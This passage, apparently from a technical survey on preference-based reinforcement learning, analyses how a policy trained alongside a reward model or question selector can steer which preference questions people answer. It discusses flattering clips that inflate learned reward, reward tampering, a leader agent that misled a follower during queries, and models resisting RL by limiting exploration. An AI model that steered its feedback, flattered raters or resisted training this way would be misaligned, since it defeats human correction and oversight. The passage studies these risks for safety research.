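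Choosing the directions at random removes the policy's influence over them. In tests, random directions did worse than the main version when there were few of them, but matched or beat it when there were more. Fixing the directions also stops later policy training from changing them.

Preference EKF has a problem if the network's inputs come from an encoder that keeps changing. It is fast because it uses each answer once and then relies on the updated beliefs. If the encoder changes, those beliefs still refer to the old features, and the learner would have to process all the earlier answers again to correct them. For images, Zhou and Biyik use features from a pretrained network.

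### One encoder with two losses

The loosest form of joint training gives one encoder two heads, small networks that work on its features. One head chooses actions and the other predicts reward. Write $\theta$ for the encoder's weights, and $u$ and $v$ for the weights of the policy head and the reward head. Training minimizes

$$L(\theta, u, v) = L_{\text{policy}}(\theta, u) + \lambda\, L_{\text{reward}}(\theta, v)$$

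where $\lambda$ sets the relative importance of the reward loss. Both losses depend on $\theta$, so every policy update changes the features on which the learner computes its uncertainty, including updates made between rounds of questions.

The policy loss is usually computed on far more data. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports several failed attempts to train the reward model and the policy in one network. The reward model had at most 60,000 samples, while the policy had 2 million episodes, or about 33 for every sample. The reward model needed many passes over its samples to keep up with the policy, which led to overfitting. The researchers trained separate networks instead.

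They tried sharing because they expected the policy's training to improve the reward model and help it stay strong enough that the policy couldn't exploit it. A second loss can improve a reward model's features. *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also trained the reward model to encode what happens after each action, and policies then learned faster and performed better. *Joint Reward Modeling* (2026) adds a language head that explains the scores of edited images. Neither extra loss trains the model to choose actions, so the results don't show how a policy loss would affect the features.

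In the 2022 experiments, the encoder in one version of the method often gave different inputs nearly the same features on robot-arm tasks. This problem, called representation collapse, is an extreme case of the shrinking feature. If an encoder collapsed completely, no question would score above zero.

#### Measuring the conflict between losses

Researchers often measure interference by checking whether two losses push the shared weights in opposite directions. *ACE-SQL* (2026) does this for a model that answers database questions in two roles, one that selects the relevant columns and one that writes the query. The two roles' gradients conflicted often throughout training, and adding them together could make the model worse at both roles. The system needed PCGrad, a correction that removes the part of each gradient that works against the other.

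*SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) argues that tasks interfere much less under reinforcement learning than under supervised training. This is encouraging for systems that train both the query model and the policy by reinforcement learning. But an ordinary reward model learns from stored answers by supervised training, so pairing it with a policy combines the two kinds of training.

Gradient conflict would also be a poor warning sign for changes in the questions. Suppose all the owner's answers so far compare clips with the same amount of noise. The reward loss then doesn't depend on the size of the noise feature. Policy training can shrink the feature tenfold without any gradient conflict, and question B's variance then falls a hundredfold.

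### One model as both policy and reward model

Several newer systems share the whole network. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *URPO*, train one 7-billion-parameter language model to write responses and to judge them. Each training batch mixes three kinds of data:

- For math and coding problems, a program checks the model's answers.
- For existing preference data, the model scores the responses to a prompt and earns more reward the better its ranking matches the recorded one.
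- For open-ended instructions, the model writes eight responses and scores them itself. These scores become the reward for writing them.

For the first 100 steps, the model practices only the first two, so that it learns to judge before its judgments count as rewards. Lu and colleagues compared this shared model with a policy trained on the scores of a separate, frozen reward model. The shared model was better at following instructions (44.84 against 42.24 on AlpacaEval, where another language model judges the responses) and scored higher on average in math (35.66 against 32.66).

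The effect of sharing on judgment is less clear. On RewardBench, a test of how well reward models pick the better response, Lu and colleagues report 85.15 for their approach and 83.55 for the separate reward model. But the model that scored 85.15 hadn't trained on the open-ended instructions, so it had never earned reward from its own scores. A version trained on those instructions but not on the math and coding problems scored 84.70. They list no RewardBench score for the full mixture. The two available scores suggest that policy training needn't damage judgment, at least on a fixed set of comparisons.

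The preference data was essential to the RewardBench score, which was only 62.39 without it. Raising its share of the full mixture from a third to three-fifths lowered the AlpacaEval score from 44.84 to 42.11 and barely changed the math average. Interference could explain the drop, but so could having fewer instructions in each batch.

*SPARK* (2025) also uses one model in both roles and turns the policy's own attempts at problems into training data for judging. It reports that better judgment and better reasoning reinforce each other. This is the opposite of the 2019 result, and the amount of data may explain the difference. If every attempt at a problem can also be used to train judgment, reward learning is no longer limited to one sample for every 33 episodes.

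Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, study a looser combination. One 8-billion-parameter model alternates between writing responses and writing rubrics (lists of criteria) for grading them, and a separate frozen model does the grading. When the model switched roles on a fixed schedule, 32% of 100 test prompts had responses that all got the same grade after 200 steps. This share was 27% to 29% between steps 400 and 800, and 44% after 1,000 steps. The policy learns nothing from a prompt when all its responses get the same grade, because the training algorithm compares each response with the others to that prompt.

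The rise to 44% could mean that the rubrics got worse at telling responses apart, or that the responses became more alike. Chen and colleagues point out that a fixed schedule can't separate the two causes. Their method checks how varied the responses are and trains the rubric writer only on groups where varied responses got similar grades. So the 44% doesn't reliably measure interference between the two roles.

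None of these systems chooses preference questions for people. A limited literature search found no measurement of how sharing a network changes the questions a rule selects. The results on interference show that training one role can affect the other, but not how often this would change the top-ranked question.

### A proposer trained alongside the policy

A system can also train a proposer network to generate candidate questions, which the fixed acquisition function then scores. The function can select only from the questions the proposer generates, so the proposer's training objective matters as much as the function.

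Let $g_\psi$ be a proposer with weights $\psi$. It offers a question $q$, the owner gives an answer $y$ with its real frequency $P^*$, and the learner updates its reward to $\hat R_{q,y}$. Let $\pi_{q,y}$ be the best policy under that learned reward, and $R^*$ the owner's true reward. An engineer could train the proposer on any of three objectives:

$$J_{\text{info}}(\psi) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim g_\psi}\big[\text{expected information gain of } q\big]$$

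$$J_{\text{true}}(\psi) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim g_\psi,\; y \sim P^*}\big[R^*(\pi_{q,y})\big]$$

$$J_{\text{learned}}(\psi) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim g_\psi,\; y \sim P^*}\big[\hat R_{q,y}(\pi_{q,y})\big]$$

The earlier example of the shelves and the porch light shows how they differ. Suppose the proposer can ask about the shelves with either a complete clip or a flattering one that ends before anyone has to look for the sugar. All owners who want the change approve of the flattering clip, but so do 60% of those who don't want it. The learner assumes that people never make mistakes, so the numbers are the same as with the vacuum cleaner.

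| Question | Information gain | True return | Return under the learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelves, complete clip | 1 bit | 5 | 5 |
| Shelves, flattering clip | 1 bit | 2.6 | 8 |
| Porch light | 1 bit | 1.5 | 1.5 |

A proposer trained for true return asks about the shelves with the complete clip. One trained for return under the learned reward uses the flattering clip. Information gain can't separate the three questions, so a proposer trained for it has no incentive to flatter, but also none to avoid it. Splitting the third objective into two parts shows where the extra return comes from:

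$$J_{\text{learned}}(\psi) = J_{\text{true}}(\psi) + \mathbb{E}\big[\hat R_{q,y}(\pi_{q,y}) - R^*(\pi_{q,y})\big]$$

The last term is the amount by which the learned reward overrates the resulting policy. It is 8 - 2.6 = 5.4 for the flattering clip and 0 for the other two questions. Only the third objective rewards the proposer for questions that raise this term. If the learner's prior and answer model are correct, the term is zero on average for every question, and the second and third objectives agree.

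Engineers can't calculate the true return during training, because the true reward is what the system is trying to learn. They can estimate information gain, but a proposer trained on it may learn to exploit errors in the uncertainty estimate. With an ensemble, for example, it could generate strange clips on which the models disagree only because they weren't trained on anything similar.

The third objective, the return under the learned reward, is the easiest to adopt by accident. If asking a question is one of the policy's actions, and reinforcement learning trains all those actions on the learned reward, then it trains the questions on that reward too. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) avoids a single reward of this kind. It uses one model to solve problems and to write rubrics for the reasoning, and rewards each role separately. But the two roles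 share all the model's weights, so an update that improves the solver still changes the rubric writer.

Even a carefully chosen reward for a proposer can preserve old mistakes. In Chen and colleagues' method, the rubric writer practices on pairs of responses that an earlier rubric barely separated. Let $m_{\text{old}}$ be the difference in grade under the earlier rubric and $m$ the difference under the new one, in the same order. The writer's reward is

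$$\text{clip}\left(\frac{m}{\max(|m_{\text{old}}|,\ 0.05)},\ -1,\ 1\right)$$

where "clip" limits the result to the range from -1 to 1. If the old difference was 0.02, a new difference of 0.05 earns the full reward of 1, while a difference of -0.05 earns -1. The writer therefore gains by confirming the earlier order more clearly and loses by reversing it. If the earlier order was wrong, the training pushes new rubrics toward the same mistake, and no person checks the pair.

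*GenEnv* (2025) shows how a policy can influence a proposer through its own performance. It trains an agent together with a generator that writes the agent's tasks, and the generator's reward is higher when the agent's success rate is closer to a fixed target. If the agent fails most of the hard tasks, the generator gets more reward for writing easier ones, so the agent's failures change its future tasks even though the reward formula stays the same. *GenEnv* generates tasks rather than preference questions, but a question proposer would have the same weakness if its reward depended on how the policy behaves.

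### When the policy defines the reward

Direct preference optimization (DPO) couples the two most tightly, because the policy's own probabilities define the reward. The method starts from the usual training goal for language models. As Liu and colleagues explain, developers want a policy $\pi$ that earns a high reward $r$ but stays close to a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model before preference training. For a prompt $x$, the goal is to maximize

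$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x, y) \;-\; \tau \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\tau$ sets the cost of moving away from the reference. The policy that maximizes this multiplies the reference probability of each response by $e^{r(x,y)/\tau}$ and divides by a total $Z(x)$, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x, y) = \tau \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \tau \log Z(x)$$

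DPO puts the current policy $\pi_\theta$ into this formula and calls the result the implicit reward. The term with $Z(x)$ is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels in comparisons. The difference in reward between two responses, called the margin, is

$$m_\theta = \tau \left( \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} \right)$$

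DPO adjusts the policy until the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to these margins, fits the recorded answers.

For example, suppose $\tau = 0.1$ and the reference gives two responses a probability of 1% each. If the current policy gives them 2% and 0.5%, the margin is 0.1 × ln 4 ≈ 0.14. If an update changes the probabilities to 4% and 0.25%, the margin doubles to 0.28. So updating the policy alone changes the reward difference that a selection rule would use.

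Updates also affect pairs that nobody has judged. Suppose training takes a small step of size $\eta$ on an answered pair with margin $m$, where the first response won. The margin $m'$ of any other pair then changes by approximately

$$\Delta m' \approx \eta\, \frac{1}{1 + e^{m}}\; \nabla_\theta m \cdot \nabla_\theta m'$$

The change is zero only if the two gradients are perpendicular, which is unlikely to be true for every other pair when the network uses the same weights for all responses. Some of the change is useful because it lets the model generalize from one answer to similar cases. But the same step also changes the responses the model writes, the scores it gives them, and which pairs a rule based on those scores would select.

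#### Active selection in online DPO

In online DPO, the current policy writes the responses that judges compare. *Random Is Hard to Beat*, published in April 2026, tests a selection rule that takes all its scores from the policy. First it estimates the policy's uncertainty about each prompt by sampling $M$ responses and averaging their negative log probabilities:

$$H(x) \approx -\frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

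It keeps the prompts with the highest values and then selects the pairs with the largest implicit reward margins, regardless of sign. The second step is almost the reverse of Zhao and Jun's search for near-ties. A large margin means the model already predicts that one response will win, so an answer is most useful when it contradicts that prediction.

A policy can lower a prompt's score by becoming predictable. Suppose a chatbot gives one of two fixed replies, a refusal or an answer, with equal probability. The uncertainty is about 0.69. If training raises the probability of the refusal to 99%, the true uncertainty falls to 0.06, and a sample of only refusals gives an estimate of 0.01. The rule would then favor other prompts, even though people might strongly object to the refusals.

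The study used four models with between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters. It used 10,000 examples for each of three goals: harmlessness, helpfulness and following instructions. Each run had 625 training steps with 64 pairs per step, and the active and random methods had the same labeling budget. AI judges supplied the labels and measured how often the trained model beat its starting version. The table shows some of the results, averaged over three runs. The last column gives the change in accuracy on general benchmarks, in percentage points.

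| Model, goal and judge | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Change in accuracy, random / active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, instructions, GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.1 / +0.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.5 / +0.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, helpfulness, Skywork | 92.5% | 72.0% | -1.6 / -0.4 |
| Gemma-2B, harmlessness, Beaver | 54.9% | 75.9% | -9.6 / +0.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, instructions, DeBERTa | 80.7% | 43.9% | +1.1 / -9.4 |

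Active selection had no consistent advantage, and each round of selection and training took 20 times as long, at 181 seconds instead of 9. The researchers think it may help avoid severe losses of general ability. With Gemma-2B on harmlessness, two of the judges led to such losses in some runs with random selection, but not with active selection. The last row of the table shows the reverse for Llama-3.2-3B on instructions. In both cases the results varied so much between runs that three runs are too few to tell whether active selection makes training more stable.

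The study tested only this one active rule, so others might do better. It also didn't measure how policy updates changed the selected pairs. Random selection ignores the policy's uncertainty and margins, so a policy update can affect the questions only through the responses the model writes.

That influence can leave the rule with no useful questions to ask. In one run with Gemma-2B and the Beaver judge, the average response shrank from 206 characters to 59 after 200 steps. From step 500 on, all 16 sampled responses were empty, yet the judge still preferred the trained model to its starting version more than 70% of the time. A pair of empty responses has a margin of exactly zero, and a person comparing them couldn't tell the system what was missing.

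## Whether training gives the agent a reason to steer

In the food example, the robot mops because mopping has the highest predicted reward, and the question about food disappears as a side effect. Running the vacuum cleaner, by contrast, makes a "yes" more likely, which raises the learned reward, so training could strengthen the habit even in a robot that has no model of why this happens. A more capable robot might also run the vacuum on purpose, because it expects the noise to produce a "yes".

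These cases need different remedies. If an engineer stops training from rewarding the noise, the robot loses its reason to run the vacuum during questions. But the same change wouldn't bring the food back into the pool, because the robot never had a reason to keep it out.

### Tracing a path from action to reward

A causal influence diagram helps to find out whether a system contains such a reason. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it maximizes, and circles for everything else that matters. An arrow into a circle or a diamond means that one thing can affect another, while an arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it decides. One path through the robot's diagram is

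$$\text{action} \to \text{pool} \to \text{question} \to \text{answer} \to \text{learned reward} \to \text{return}$$

where the return is the total reward that training tries to increase.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) prove in *Agent Incentives* that a diagram with one decision allows an "instrumental control incentive" on a variable if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through that variable to a reward. Choosing a whole policy can count as the one decision. The test for whether the incentive is present starts with the best policy and changes that variable to what it would have been if the agent had acted differently, leaving the agent's other effects alone. If the expected return changes, the agent has a reason to control that variable.

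Suppose we calculate the robot's return using the reward function it has learned after the owner answers. The best policy is to run the vacuum, which gives an expected return of 8. If the owner answered as they would in a quiet room, the expected return would be 5, so controlling the answer adds 3. If the episode ends before the owner answers, the answer can't change the return, so the robot has no incentive to control it.

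Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, say that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases the reward it observes. They stress that a diagram can rule out such a goal but can't show that one exists. If the learner knew how often people say "yes" to stop the noise, the robot would do better with the vacuum off, as in the earlier example, but its diagram would look the same. A diagram also doesn't show how strong an incentive is.

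Engineers can sometimes design the reward so that an agent gains nothing by influencing people. In an example from Everitt, Carey and colleagues, a system recommends posts and earns reward for clicks, so it may gain by making users' opinions more extreme and their clicks easier to predict. They suggest rewarding it instead for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts. Changing a user's opinions then has no effect on the reward, provided the model predicts what the user would have clicked with their original opinions. If the model is trained on data from users whose opinions have already shifted, those shifts affect its predictions and therefore the reward.

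### Agents that count future updates and agents that ignore them

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues compare several agents in a grid world where the agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly gives 1 point for each rock and -1 for each diamond. If the agent visits the user, the user corrects both numbers. The agent can also flip either number itself by stepping on a particular square.

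A standard agent maximizes whatever reward it will receive, so it sets both numbers to 1 and collects everything. Current-reward optimization, an idea that goes back to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber, removes this motive. The agent judges all future states by the reward function it has now. If $\phi_t$ stands for the reward function's parameters at time $t$, then at time $k$ the agent maximizes

$$\sum_{t>k} R(s_t;\ \phi_k) \quad\text{instead of}\quad \sum_{t>k} R(s_t;\ \phi_t)$$

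This leaves open what the agent assumes about its later actions, which will follow the later reward functions. An agent that takes this into account avoids the user, because it would stop collecting rocks after a correction. An agent that plans as if its present reward function will guide all its later actions has no reason to avoid the user or change the numbers. In the example, the user corrects this agent and it gathers diamonds.

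The same three agents would treat the question about the kitchen shelves differently. As before, rearranging the shelves has a learned reward of 1 until the owner answers, and leaving them alone is worth 0. The table shows how much reward each agent expects, using its own way of counting reward.

| Agent | Quiet question | Question beside the vacuum | No question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes the reward it will have later | 5 | 8 | 1 |
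| Uses its current reward and counts updates | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Uses its current reward and ignores updates | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The agent in the second row will rearrange the shelves half the time after a quiet question, 80% of the time after a noisy one, and always if nobody asks. Rearranging always scores higher under its current reward, so the agent gains by keeping the question out of the pool. The agent in the third row expects to rearrange the shelves in every case, so the question makes no difference to it.

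An agent that is indifferent to the question can still affect it while pursuing something else. For example, if the third agent gets an extra 0.1 for a clean floor, it will run the vacuum while the owner is answering.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues show that an agent of this type has no instrumental goal to influence its reward function if the reward depends only on the state of the world and the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. Systems that choose questions can break the second condition, because the reward model also determines what people are doing when they answer. Suppose questions about the kitchen bring the owner into the kitchen, where they drop crumbs, and the robot earns reward for sweeping up the crumbs. The robot then gains from questions about the kitchen even though it ignores every update.

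### What an ordinary training step leaves out

An ordinary policy-gradient method, such as REINFORCE or PPO, resembles the agent in the third row. It collects episodes, scores them with the current reward model and makes the higher-scoring actions more probable. The scores don't reflect later changes to the reward model, so an action gets no credit for changing later questions.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, derive the missing part. Let $\theta$ be the policy's weights and $\phi^*(\theta)$ the reward model's weights after it has retrained on that policy's outputs. If $J(\theta, \phi)$ is the return of the policy under a given reward model, the chain rule gives the full effect of changing the policy:

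$$\frac{d}{d\theta} J(\theta, \phi^*(\theta)) = \frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial J}{\partial \phi}\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}$$

Ordinary methods compute only the first term. The second, which the paper calls the parameter-steering gradient, measures how the policy affects the return by changing the reward model. The paper's system has no acquisition function (a rule for selecting questions). Adding one would create another route from $\theta$ to $\phi^*$, because the policy would also affect which pairs people judge.

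Gauthier and colleagues argue that leaving out the second term can make matters worse. A policy that ignores retraining exploits the reward model's mistakes, and retraining on the resulting data can reinforce them. In their small simulations, this reinforcement was especially likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true reward. A policy that anticipates retraining has less to gain from exploiting a mistake that people will soon correct.

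Their approximate version of the second term adjusts the predicted reward $r$ of each response by

$$-\gamma\,(r - U)\,\lVert \nabla_\phi r \rVert^2$$

where $U$ is the response's true value, $\gamma$ sets the strength of the adjustment, and the last factor measures how much one training step on the response changes its own score. Suppose $r = 3$, $U = 1$ and $\gamma \lVert \nabla_\phi r \rVert^2 = 0.5$. The adjusted reward is 3 - 0.5 × 2 = 2, so the overrated response becomes less attractive.

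They tested a similar adjustment for comparisons on a language model with 1 billion parameters, using 817 questions about truthfulness and another language model as the judge. The adjusted model won 440 comparisons against an ordinarily trained one, lost 256 and tied 121. However, the adjustment used the simulated judge's true preferences when selecting responses for training, an advantage the ordinary method didn't have. A version that estimated the adjustment from successive reward models won 242, lost 201 and tied 374, a much smaller gain.

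These results assume that the answers used for retraining are accurate. Retraining moves the reward model toward whatever value the answers imply. If a flattering response persuades people that it is worth 5, then 5 replaces $U$ and the adjusted reward is 3 - 0.5 × (3 - 5) = 4, so anticipating retraining makes the flattering response more attractive. Anticipating retraining is therefore harmful when the policy can mislead people, although it helps when they will correct a mistake.

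### How training can credit a change in the questions

Training can reinforce an action for its effect on which questions are asked if an episode lasts long enough to include an update to the reward. Suppose the robot runs the vacuum with probability $p$ and the episode continues after the owner's answer. The policy gradient then raises the log-odds of running the vacuum in proportion to $p(1-p)(8-5)$, which is 0.75 at $p = 0.5$. If the episode ends before the answer, the gradient is zero.

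In Hu and colleagues' walking task, the agent completes 20 short episodes between rounds of questions, so this kind of credit should hardly matter. But a household robot whose return covers several months would go through many updates in a single episode.

When an agent's training includes another learner's updates, the agent can learn to mislead that learner. *Oracles & Followers* (2022) trained a "leader" to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a "follower" that first queried the leader to work out how to respond. During the queries, the leader behaved as if it would reciprocate cooperation, which led the follower to cooperate. The leader then defected throughout the actual game. It received no reward during the queries, so misrepresenting its behavior did not reduce its reward. A reward learner would be vulnerable to the same strategy if a policy's return counted only what happened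 after the questions ended.

Shortening the horizon over which training assigns credit removes this route. *MONA* (2025) trains an agent on its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how much each action improves later prospects. The agent can still learn useful long-term behavior, but only if the overseer recognizes its value. The method reduces reward hacking that takes several steps, but the agent can still exploit an error in the reward or the overseer's estimate for a single step.

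Training can also credit an action for its effect on the questions if the agent's state includes the learner's beliefs, as in Armstrong and colleagues' grid world. The agent then estimates a value for each combination of physical state and belief. For the shelves, the value is 10 if the learner is sure that the owner wants them rearranged, 0 if it is sure that the owner doesn't, and 1 if nobody has asked. An algorithm that carries these values across updates learns that running the vacuum leads to the value of 10 in 80% of cases. It can do so even from short episodes, because the estimated value stands in for the rewards that come later.

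Whether the agent has a reason to steer also depends on the learning algorithm. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) study agents whose chosen actions can be overridden. Q-learning, which assumes the agent will take the best action next, ignores these overrides. Sarsa, which learns from the action the agent actually takes next, adapts to them. Based on results like these, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues suggest that Q-learning may naturally ignore reward updates, while some versions of Sarsa may take them into account.

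A system that computes the parameter-steering gradient gives direct credit for steering, because it differentiates through the reward update. An engineer might add such a gradient to make the policy anticipate corrections, as Gauthier and colleagues do.

Finally, developers can give a habit credit without any gradient by keeping the training runs with the highest learned reward. Suppose 5 of 20 robots happen to run the vacuum during questions, and averaged over many households, those 5 score 8 each and the others score 5. If developers replace the four lowest-scoring robots with copies of the four best after each round, the number with the habit rises from 5 to 9, 13, 17 and then 20, even if no robot's own training rewards the habit.

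### Hidden incentives in small learners

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied this kind of selection in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. "Auto-induced distributional shift" means that an algorithm's behavior changes the data it later receives. They call an incentive to cause such a shift hidden if a learner wouldn't pursue it more often than chance, even after unlimited training. Changing the training method can reveal the incentive even when the reward stays the same.

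They built two simple tests. In one, a learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so its best immediate prediction is zero for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other is no longer random at the next step. This adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now but makes the next prediction easier.

In the other test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action. Defecting adds 0.5 to the current reward but subtracts 1 from the next one. An agent that always cooperates therefore averages 0 per step, while one that always defects averages -0.5. The researchers set the learning algorithm to maximize only the current reward, so the agent was supposed to defect, and it failed the test if it mostly cooperated.

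Learners trained with ordinary gradient methods almost always passed both tests. Many failed under population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best. Failures were more common when populations were larger (up to 1,000 learners) and when copying was more frequent.

Some agents failed even when the copying took place after every step, so that each selection was based on a single reward. Krueger and colleagues suggest that an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, and therefore benefits from its own earlier choice. Selection then favors cooperative agents even though cooperating lowers the current reward.

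Q-learning failed in 10 of 30 runs without any selection between learners. These failures required an unusual start, with one invented memory of repeated defection and a first state that followed cooperation. Without that start, the agent always learned to defect. But some failures lasted 50,000 steps, so setting an algorithm to optimize only the current reward doesn't guarantee that it will behave that way.

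They also simulated a news recommender whose choices changed both the users' interests and the mix of users. With population-based training, the recommender's predictions became accurate sooner, but the users also changed faster. At the same accuracy, population-based training changed the users more than ordinary training did when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below.

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved the learners between copies of the environment after each step, so that the later benefits of a learner's actions in one copy went to the next learner to arrive. This reduced the unwanted behavior to nearly the ordinary level in both tests, although small populations with very frequent copying still cooperated up to 20% of the time. In the news simulation, moving the learners didn't noticeably reduce the changes in users. The researchers think this was because the copies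 had become too different for one learner to do well in all of them.

The remedy would be awkward to apply to preference questions. Developers could move policies between households that each have their own reward model, but the households might want different things. If all the policies share one reward model, moving them doesn't help, because each policy still benefits from its own influence on that model.

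These experiments are now mainly of historical interest. They used very small learners and no preference questions, and a limited literature search found no later replication. They are good evidence that selection can reveal an incentive that ordinary training hides, but they don't show how strong the effect would be in a large language model.

### Influence that an agent plans

An agent can have an incentive to influence the questions without intending to influence them. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes an agent's reasons for choosing its policy from whether the best policies would benefit from controlling something. A robot that picked up the vacuum habit through training benefits from the owner's "yes", but it may not represent the owner's answer at all.

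The difference would show in a new situation, such as when the vacuum breaks. A robot with only a trained habit would have no substitute, while a robot that planned to get a "yes" might turn on the blender. A policy that already has a goal and understands how its training works could also plan to steer the questions toward that goal, even if none of the routes described above gives it credit for doing so.

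*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence. It found that language models prepared to resist reinforcement learning could do so by strategically limiting what they explored. This result concerns training outcomes rather than question selection.

None of these experiments trained a policy alongside a rule that chose preference questions for people, so they don't show that a policy would learn through ordinary training to steer such a rule, or that it would plan to do so.

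## Drawing questions from a source other than the policy

Correcting the robot's incentives won't bring the question about food back into the pool, but engineers can take the candidate clips from another source, such as a simulator or an exploration phase that ends before reward learning starts. The policy then can't remove a behavior from the pool by no longer producing it. But the policy also stops supplying clips of its own mistakes, which people need to notice that the learned reward overrates a behavior.

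### Collecting all the behavior before the first answer

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, propose an algorithm called REGIME that finishes collecting behavior before anyone answers a question. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and it works as follows:

1. The system explores the environment without any reward and learns a model of what happens after each action.
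2. Using this model, it plans pairs of policies whose behavior differs in ways that the earlier pairs haven't covered.
3. It runs the two policies in each pair and records a trajectory from each.
4. People compare the two trajectories in every pair.
5. The system finds the reward weights under which those answers are most probable, and then computes the policy that earns the most reward with those weights.

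The second step works like an acquisition function, but it scores pairs of policies before their trajectories exist. Let $\phi(\pi)$ be the average total of each feature along a trajectory of policy $\pi$, and let $x = \phi(\pi_0) - \phi(\pi_1)$ be the difference between two policies. The system chooses the pair with the highest value of

$$\sqrt{x^\top \Sigma^{-1} x}$$

and then adds $xx^\top$ to the matrix $\Sigma$, which keeps track of what the pairs have covered so far.

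Suppose $\Sigma$ starts as the identity matrix and the household robot can produce two types of pairs. The policies in a type A pair differ by 2 in speed, and those in a type B pair differ by 1 in noise. Type A scores 2 and type B scores 1, so the system plans a type A pair first. This raises the speed entry of $\Sigma$ from 1 to 5 and lowers type A's score to about 0.89. Type B now scores higher, and from then on the system alternates between the two.

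This calculation doesn't use any answers, so the pool is the same whatever the owner wants, and a learner can safely ignore where the pool came from. The policy that will train on the learned reward doesn't exist yet, so it can't affect the pool. It can't change the features either, because engineers choose them in advance.

Zhan and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the final policy's true value is within $\epsilon$ of the best available policy's, provided the number of comparisons is at least on the order of

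$$\lambda \left(\frac{\kappa\, d\, H^2 B R}{\epsilon}\right)^{2} \ln\frac{1}{\delta}$$

ignoring further logarithmic factors. Here $d$ is the number of features, $H$ is the number of steps in a trajectory, $B$ and $R$ limit the size of the weights and features, and $\lambda$ sets the starting value of $\Sigma$. Halving the permitted loss $\epsilon$ therefore takes about four times as many answers. The number of possible states doesn't appear in the formula. A larger house may take longer to explore, but its owner doesn't have to answer more questions unless it also adds features or steps.

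The factor $\kappa$ measures how hard it is to infer rewards from comparisons, and it grows exponentially with the highest total reward a trajectory can earn. It is about 5 when that maximum is 1 and about 22,000 when it is 10. Since the formula squares $\kappa$, raising the maximum from 1 to 10 multiplies the required number of answers by almost 19 million. Large gaps in reward are hard to measure because the better trajectory nearly always wins. Under the Bradley-Terry formula with $\beta = 1$, it wins 99.995% of the time with a gap of 10 and 99.998% with a gap of 11.

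To avoid this, Zhan and colleagues also describe a version in which people compare two actions in the same state. The number of answers needed then depends on how much a single action can matter, which is usually much less than the total reward. But people must judge each action by what the best policy would do afterwards, and an owner may not know what it would do.

The guarantee also depends on the features. If they leave out something the owner cares about, REGIME's exploration need not cover it. This exploration could also be dangerous. A robot that must cover every combination of features before it knows any preferences might throw out good food or drive fast near people.

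### When the answers guide the exploration

REGIME is also hard to run, because its second step searches over all pairs of policies. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this search is computationally intractable even when the states can be listed in a table. Instead of searching, their system draws random reward weights from a normal distribution centered on its current estimate, trains a policy on those weights with ordinary reinforcement learning, and records what the policy does.

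In the more practical version of the method, the system collects a batch of such trajectories. It pairs each one with a trajectory from a policy trained on the current estimate itself and selects the pairs that add the most information about the weights. Like REGIME's, this selection rule depends only on the trajectories' features. But the candidates come from policies trained on rewards near the learned one, so earlier answers affect which behavior enters the pool.

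Suppose the answers so far have led the system to estimate a weight of -1 for throwing out old food, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A policy throws out the food only if it trains on a positive weight, which happens in 2.3% of draws. With 20 policies, the chance that at least one throws out the food is only 37%. If a few mistaken answers have made the estimate too low, the clip that could correct it will often be missing.

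This loop is weaker than the one in a system whose policy only maximizes the learned reward. The distribution stays wide in any direction the comparisons haven't covered, so an untested behavior still has a fair chance of appearing. The distribution narrows as comparisons accumulate, whether or not people answered them correctly.

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues also analyze a version that centers the distribution on zero. Half of the policies would then throw out the food, whatever the answers. The answers affect only the final estimate, so this version breaks the loop as REGIME does, but without the intractable search. The number of comparisons it needs grows with $\kappa d^3/\epsilon^2$, compared with $\kappa^2 d^2/\epsilon^2$ for REGIME, so its guarantee is better when $\kappa$ is larger than the number of features.

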